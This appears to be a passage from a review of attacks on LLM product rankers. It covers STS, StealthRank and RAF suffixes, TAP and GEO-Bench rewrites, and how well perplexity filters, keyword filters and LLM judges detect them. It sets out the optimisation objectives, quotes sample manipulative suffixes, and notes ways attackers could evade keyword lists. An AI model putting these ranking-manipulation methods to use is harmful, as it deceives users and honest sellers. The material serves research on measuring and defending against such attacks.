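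*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) instead had participants compare pairs of promotional texts, one from its own attack, RAF, and one from StealthRank, without knowing which was which. Participants more often chose RAF's text as the more fluent and the more persuasive, and StealthRank's as the more artificial or adversarial. But both texts in each pair were manipulated, so a participant could prefer RAF's and still find it suspicious.

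An exercise in *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) comes closer to an ordinary search. Participants enter the query "Tylenol" and read the top five results. The facilitator reveals that one is manipulated only after they have written down their observations. It is a Wikipedia biography of Helen Keaney, normally ranked 17th, with the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" added to its title and extract. However, participants are told to read every extract carefully and asked whether any result seems out of place. A biography among results for a painkiller is also much easier to spot than a fluent sentence in an article about medicine.

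## Fluent manipulation of LLM rankers and detection by LLM judges

An LLM ranker reads all the candidates in a single prompt and lists them in order. It gives no relevance score for attackers to raise, so they try to increase the probability that its answer begins with their product. Operators can ask a language model to judge whether a description contains text meant to influence a ranking, which neither perplexity nor a grammar check measures.

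### A suffix with no fluency term

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, called their attack STS, for "strategic text sequence". It adds a suffix to the product's description and chooses the tokens that minimise

L = −log p("1. [product name]" | prompt)

The prompt contains a system instruction, the descriptions of all the products, and the user's request. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the target opening of its answer, so a probability of 2% gives a loss of 3.9 and 50% gives 0.69. The loss does not account for fluency. The search starts from a row of asterisks and replaces them using GCG, the gradient search behind the jailbreak strings of 2023.

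The test catalogue contained ten fictitious coffee machines. When a user asked for an affordable one, Llama-2 almost never recommended the ColdBrew Master, which cost $199. After 100 rounds of search for an adversarial suffix, Llama-2 put this machine first. The suffix contains text such as "expect formatted XVI RETedly", which any perplexity filter should catch.

The attack also depended on product order. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the products in the prompt, a suffix built for one fixed order improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of runs. Also shuffling the products during the search for a suffix made the suffix much more reliable.

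### StealthRank's penalty on promotional words

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, added two terms to this loss. Their search minimises

E = 50 · E_rank + E_fluency + 5 · E_words

E_rank is the same loss as in STS. E_fluency measures how far the suffix departs from the words the language model would predict at each position. E_words penalises words and phrases such as "top", "recommend" and "must promote", which a keyword filter could catch even in a fluent sentence.

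Like Song and colleagues' search for collisions, StealthRank works with soft words and turns them into real ones later. It takes 2,000 gradient steps and adds random noise at each one, a procedure called Langevin dynamics. The noise starts strong, so that the search can leave a poor region, and then fades. After the last step, StealthRank keeps the most probable word at each position.

Tang and colleagues tested StealthRank on four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They compared it with STS and with TAP, an earlier attack in which a language model writes text to place before the product description and revises it based on the resulting ranks. On three catalogues of ten products, StealthRank brought the target to an average rank of 1.46 with Llama, compared with 3.50 for STS and 4.00 for TAP. The perplexity of the inserted text alone was 76 for StealthRank, 2,449 for STS and 35 for TAP.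 TAP's insertions were the most fluent on all four models, but at least 60% of its insertions for these catalogues contained a promotional word.

In a small test on coffee machines, avoiding those words seems to have made StealthRank's text less natural. The full method reached an average rank of 1.2 with a perplexity of 72, and 6% of its successful suffixes contained a listed word. When Tang and colleagues removed the word penalty and gave fluency more weight, perplexity fell to 59, but 88% of the successful suffixes contained a listed word. The average rank was 1.1, a difference within the noise. An attacker in this test could apparently have achieved both fluency and a high rank by writing openly promotional text.

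### RAF's choice between rank and readability

RAF, the attack in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, builds its suffix from left to right and uses real tokens throughout. It has a target loss, which falls as the ranker becomes more likely to name the product first, and a readability loss, the negative log-probability of the new token given the description and the suffix so far. For each position:

1. Use the gradient of the target loss, together with the language model's next-token probabilities, to shortlist 512 tokens.
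2. Compute both losses exactly for each shortlisted token, and combine them as

   total = 40 · L_target + w · L_read
3. Draw a token at random, strongly favouring low totals. Repeat the process until the choice settles, then move to the next position.

The weight w changes with the context:

w = 2 · (H_max − H) / H_max

H is the entropy of the language model's next-token prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, and H_max is the entropy when all tokens are equally likely. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, H_max is 11.76. Suppose token A has a target loss of 1.20 and a readability loss of 7, while token B has 1.30 and 4. When entropy is low, with H at 1.2, w is 1.80 and the totals are 60.6 for A and 59.2 for B, so the search favours the more readable B. When entropy is high, with H at 6, w is 0.98 and the totals are 54.9 and 55.9, so the search favours A. The attack therefore puts its odd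 words where many continuations are plausible and an unusual one stands out less.

On the same three catalogues with Llama-3.1-8B, RAF reached an average rank of 3.69 with a perplexity of 14.1. Without the readability loss, the rank worsened to 5.01 and the perplexity rose to 75.1. The readability loss can't raise the rank of the best possible suffix, so it must have helped the search find better ones. The paper reports that without this loss, the shortlist changed so much between rounds that the search had difficulty converging.

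RAF can also fail by being too fluent. One camera suffix continued the description with "suitable for a wide range of applications, including film, television" but did not improve the camera's rank. In other cases, the search gave different coffee machines nearly the same phrases, such as "stainless steel body". An operator could find these phrases by looking for repeated text across listings, even if each listing read well by itself.

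### Two papers, one ranker and very different ranks

The StealthRank and RAF papers use the same catalogues and rankers, but their figures for the same attacks differ widely. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the three catalogues.

| Attack | Rank in StealthRank's test | Perplexity of suffix alone | Rank in RAF's test | Perplexity of description and suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
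| STS | 3.50 | 2,449 | 6.46 | 119 |
| StealthRank | 1.46 | 76 | 6.41 | 59 |
| RAF | – | – | 3.69 | 14 |

The perplexities differ partly because RAF's test includes the original description, which reduces the suffix's effect on the score. The difference in ranks is harder to explain. With ten products and no attack, the average rank should be about 5.5, so StealthRank did slightly worse in RAF's test than no attack would. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* says the earlier tests always placed the target last in the prompt, but Tang and colleagues say they placed it at random.

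RAF's results also weaken on a newer ranker. Its suffixes for the camera catalogue, built on Llama, gave an average rank of 5.76 on GPT-5.1, compared with 5.95 for StealthRank. Both figures are worse than the 5.5 expected with no attack, although *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* calls this partial effectiveness.

### GEO-Bench and its measure of rank gain

*GEO-Bench* compares 15 methods on the same test. Three are the gradient attacks STS, StealthRank and RAF. Two use a language model to write a suffix. Zero-Shot prompts the model once, while TAP tries suffixes on the ranker, keeps the best five at each stage, and asks the model for variations on them. The other ten rewrite the whole description in a set style, for example by adding statistics or sounding more authoritative, without querying the ranker. The benchmark calls these ten "white-hat" methods, a term for search optimisation that follows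 the rules.

The test used 729 targets from 83 lists of seven to ten items, mostly products. For each target, the researchers shuffled the list into ten orders and took the median rank before and after the edit. The normalised rank gain is

NRG = (rank before − rank after) / (L − 1)

where L is the number of items. Moving from last place to first gives 1, and no movement gives 0. In a list of ten, moving from rank 7 to rank 5.5 gives 1.5/9, or 0.17. The researchers averaged the gains within each of five datasets and then across the datasets.

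This table shows the gains on Llama-3.1-8B, the model the gradient attacks used to build their suffixes. The perplexity ratio is the edited description's perplexity divided by the original's, measured with Vicuna-7B.

| Method | Rank gain | Moved to first place | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS (30 targets only) | 0.013 | 0% | 8.97 |
| RAF | 0.026 | 6% | 1.56 |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 10% | 4.32 |
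| Zero-Shot | 0.053 | 7% | 0.69 |
| TAP, written by Llama-3.1-8B | 0.179 | 24% | 0.77 |
| TAP, written by Qwen2.5-14B | 0.177 | 22% | 0.75 |
| Content Improvement | 0.125 | 22% | 0.43 |
| Quotes | 0.105 | 15% | 0.70 |
| Citations | 0.098 | 12% | 0.84 |
| Statistics | 0.090 | 10% | 0.83 |
| Authoritative | 0.083 | 9% | 0.86 |
| LLM Guidance | 0.079 | 15% | 0.36 |

(Content Improvement combines all the styles, and LLM Guidance puts a summary for a language model in front of the description.)

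The gains are modest. In a list of ten, a gain of 0.125 is little more than one place, and StealthRank's 0.031 is about a quarter of a place. Even so, all six rewrites in the table did better than the gradient suffixes, without access to the ranker.

They also made the descriptions more predictable, as did the suffixes from Zero-Shot and TAP. A filter that looks for unusually high perplexity would find nothing in most of these texts. But three of the four rewrites left out of the table raised perplexity by 4% to 24%, and they gained at most 0.02. On the dataset that includes news and web pages, most of the rewrites raised perplexity slightly. The benchmark gives average perplexity ratios, not detection rates, so it doesn't show how many RAF suffixes a filter would catch. A filter would probably have caught very few on one dataset, where RAF's ratio was 0.99.

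The order of the methods was similar on the other three LLM rankers, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini, but the size of the gains varied. Content Improvement gained 0.279 on Mistral and 0.082 on GPT-4o-mini, where no method exceeded 0.099. All four rankers are small or older models, so the benchmark doesn't show how much these edits would change a current model's rankings.

The methods performed quite differently on the cross-encoder, BGE. Adding quotations gained 0.071 to 0.177 on the LLM rankers but lost 0.103 on BGE, perhaps because the quotations make the text less similar to the query. StealthRank gained 0.115 on BGE, more than on any LLM ranker. *GEO-Bench* suggests that StealthRank's suffixes repeat product words, which would make the description more similar to the query.

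### The effect of an unseen prompt

TAP tried its suffixes under the benchmark's own ranking prompt, while each gradient attack built its suffixes under a different prompt from the one the benchmark used to score them. Because of this difference, the table does not establish that fluent text is inherently stronger.

*GEO-Bench* shows that the evaluation set-up matters by scoring the same StealthRank suffixes with two scripts. The average gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's original script and 0.05 with the benchmark's. On the catalogues from the StealthRank and RAF papers, the gain fell from 0.43 to 0.03. In a list of ten, 0.43 is almost four places, roughly the improvement that Tang and colleagues reported. The suffixes' fluency can't explain the drop, because their wording stayed the same.

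The scripts differ in how they format the conversation for Llama, list the products, phrase the request and combine results over different orders. The researchers didn't test these changes separately. Tang and colleagues' examples suggest that small changes in wording can alter a suffix's effect. One suffix containing "a5-in grinder" put a coffee machine first, while a version with "price-in grinder" left it out of the answer.

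The rewrites and Zero-Shot were also created without access to the benchmark's prompt, so the results show that ordinary persuasive text stays effective better than these suffixes when the prompt changes. They don't show how much requiring fluency weakens an attack when the attacker knows the prompt. Measuring that would require running a gradient attack on the deployed prompt with and without a fluency term, which the benchmark doesn't do.

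Results also vary by dataset, which the averages don't show. STS produced valid suffixes for only 30 targets, all from the dataset where no method gained more than 0.063, so its average of 0.013 isn't comparable with the others. RAF gained 0.18 on the largest dataset, close to the 0.19 for added quotations, but lowered the target's rank on two others. With all targets weighted equally, RAF's average rises from 0.026 to 0.097.

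### Asking a language model about intent

*GEO-Bench* uses Qwen2.5-14B as its judge and prompts it with one description at a time, asking whether the text is manipulative toward a ranking system. The prompt gives examples to look for, including instructions aimed at an AI, garbled tokens, and exaggerated claims that don't inform a buyer. The score is the probability of "Yes". The LLM filters used against dense-retriever attacks, by contrast, checked only whether a text made sense.

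The judge did well by AUROC, scoring at least 0.70 on every method that gained at least 0.05. The three styles it could barely tell from the originals, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.60, gained almost nothing.

The researchers also set a threshold at which the judge flagged 6% of the original descriptions, the same share that a keyword filter of 24 words and 54 phrases flagged. The last three columns show the gain that remains when the operator replaces each flagged edit with the original text. In the last column, the operator replaces an edit if either filter flags it. The judge's threshold there is set so that the two filters together flag about 10% of originals.

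| Method | Judge AUROC | Flagged by judge | Gain left after judge | After keywords | After either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS | 1.00 | 100% | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| RAF | 0.90 | 55% | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.003 |
| StealthRank | 1.00 | 100% | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| Zero-Shot | 0.80 | 15% | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| TAP, Llama | 0.95 | 60% | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| TAP, Qwen | 0.88 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
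| Content Improvement | 0.91 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Quotes | 0.98 | 76% | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| Citations | 0.93 | 63% | 0.030 | 0.053 | 0.023 |
| Statistics | 0.96 | 74% | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Authoritative | 0.72 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| LLM Guidance | 0.83 | 18% | 0.075 | 0.048 | 0.046 |

The judge caught about three quarters of the edits that added quotations or statistics, but only 10% of the authoritative ones. One authoritative rewrite calls a blender "the ultimate choice for families" and otherwise restates its specifications in grander language, much as ordinary advertising does. For Authoritative, LLM Guidance and Content Improvement, the judge missed over 90% of the edits that reached first place.

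The keyword filter caught a different set of texts. It flagged 74% of Content Improvement's texts and removed most of their gain, but flagged only 19% of those with added statistics. With both filters, no rewrite kept a gain above 0.046, but TAP still kept 0.081 when Qwen wrote the suffixes. An attacker who knew the word list could also avoid it easily. TAP's instructions already banned several of the listed words, yet 44% of the Llama-written suffixes contained a word or phrase from the list. Checking the suffixes against the list before publication would have let the attacker discard those and try again.

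Part of the gap between the AUROC and the detection rate probably comes from using one threshold for all five datasets. The AUROC compares edits with originals from the same dataset, so it isn't lowered when the judge gives one dataset higher scores overall than another. At a shared threshold with an average false-positive rate of about 5%, the judge flagged 17% of the originals in one product dataset and none in the largest. A separate threshold for the largest dataset could have caught more edits there without many false positives. But when the researchers set the threshold on four datasets and applied it to the fifth, the judge flagged up to 43% of the originals there.

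A false-positive rate of 6% is also high for a live catalogue. If errors were independent, nearly half of all lists of ten honest descriptions would have at least one wrongly flagged.

### How the stealth claims hold up

Tang and colleagues present StealthRank as an attack that avoids explicit traces of manipulation. In their test, its suffixes had much lower perplexity than STS's but usually contained promotional words more often, though less often than TAP's insertions. Their human study collected 183 judgments and compared StealthRank only with STS, whose suffixes are visibly garbled. On *GEO-Bench*, StealthRank more than quadrupled perplexity, and the judge flagged all of its edited descriptions, 54% of which contained a listed word or phrase. One suffix for a blender ends "you promote this blender at the top of recommendation".

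RAF's claim to fluency is better supported. On the catalogues from its own paper, it raised the perplexity of the descriptions by only 20% on average. Its suffixes also got past the judge 45% of the time, but those that did brought no average gain in rank. This fits a failure that *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* describes, where a suffix reads naturally because it no longer promotes the product. None of these attacks was trained against a judge, so an attacker who used one while optimizing the text might do better.

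### What the judge's instructions leave out

An LLM judge's ability to catch an attack depends heavily on what it is prompted to look for. Yu and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to score each text from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, social proof, urgency, comparison with rivals, and a story that leads to a verdict. In practice, their system flags a text when any one device scores about 0.8 or higher. It caught 90% of invented product arguments and 96% of invented reviews, and flagged 1.2% of honest texts. On web pages, where the arguments sounded less like a sales pitch, detection rates fell to 50% and 77%.

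Yu and colleagues also tested four of the same rewriting styles as *GEO-Bench*, on product descriptions from Amazon.

| Added to the description | Flagged in GEO-Bench (6% false positives) | AUROC | Flagged by Yu and colleagues (about 1%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 76% | 0.98 | 70% | 0.98 |
| Citations | 63% | 0.93 | 13% | 0.95 |
| Statistics | 74% | 0.96 | 3% | 0.75 |
| Authoritative tone | 10% | 0.72 | 2% | 0.69 |

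For citations, the two AUROCs are close, so most of the difference comes from the stricter threshold. For statistics, the judges themselves seem to differ. Yu and colleagues told their judge to treat plain ratings and specifications as normal, and it classed added numbers as only weak social proof.

The two judges differ most on StealthRank. GEO-Bench's judge flagged all of StealthRank's suffixes, while Yu and colleagues' judge flagged none of those it evaluated. Garbled text contains no persuasion, and only GEO-Bench's instructions mention garbled text.

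Some texts can improve a product's rank without persuasion or odd wording. Yu and colleagues had a language model list every possible user and setting for a product, and the resulting text improved the product's rank for 17.5% of queries. Their system flagged it in 0.8% of cases. To object to such a text, a judge would need information on whether the product suits all those uses.

LLM judges may also be worse at detecting attacks written by particular models. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of this field, warns that LLM judges can introduce stylistic bias and circularity, and recommends using different model families to write and to judge, with a check against human ratings. GEO-Bench has no human ratings, and its judge, Qwen2.5-14B, is also one of the two models that write TAP's suffixes. The judge flagged 22% of the suffixes that Qwen wrote and 60% of those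 that Llama wrote, though the two versions had almost the same ranking gains. Qwen may write more subtly, but the judge may also be less likely to flag its own style. In their main test, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write the attacks, rank the products and judge the texts. They repeated part of it with GPT-4o as judge and got nearly the same flags, but the two models are from the same family.

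### Optimisation or manipulation

These detection rates count every flagged rewrite as a correct detection. That is hard to dispute when the rewrite invents a testimonial, but less clear when a seller has hired someone to write a better description. *GEO-Bench* itself classes all ten rewriting styles as white-hat. Yu and colleagues tested nearly the same styles, but decided beforehand that added quotations, citations and statistics, an authoritative tone and keyword stuffing were manipulation, and that clearer wording and technical terms were legitimate. A flag on clearer wording is therefore a false positive in their test, but raises the detection rates above.

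Neither judge checks facts. A judge that reads only the description can't distinguish a real laboratory result from an invented one stated in the same words. If it flags three quarters of texts with added statistics, it may also flag descriptions from honest sellers who publish real test data. The false-positive rates don't measure this, because the researchers calculated them on original descriptions, which may contain few such statistics.

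Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, argue that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent rather than mechanism, and that statistics, citations and authoritative phrasing are also typical of good, honest pages. They studied search engines that write an answer from retrieved documents, and counted an attack as successful if the answer used the rewritten document as a source. Across five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded in 50.3% of cases without a defence and 50.0% with a perplexity filter. The main results don't include how often the answers used the same documents before rewriting, so the 50% can't all be attributed to the attack.

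A fixed instruction to scrutinise possibly manipulated sources lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5.5 from 45.5% to 36.4%, but it also made the model draw less on ordinary documents. Li and colleagues' measure of that use fell from 90% to 72%.

A ranker trained to prefer original documents to rewritten versions worked much better, reducing the success rate on GPT-5.5 to 10.1% with almost no loss of ordinary sources. This suggests that a model can learn to recognize rewriting even when perplexity doesn't detect it. But the rewrites in this test kept the facts of the originals, and the training treated every rewrite as an attack, so an honest site owner who used the same tools to clarify an accurate page would probably lose rank too.
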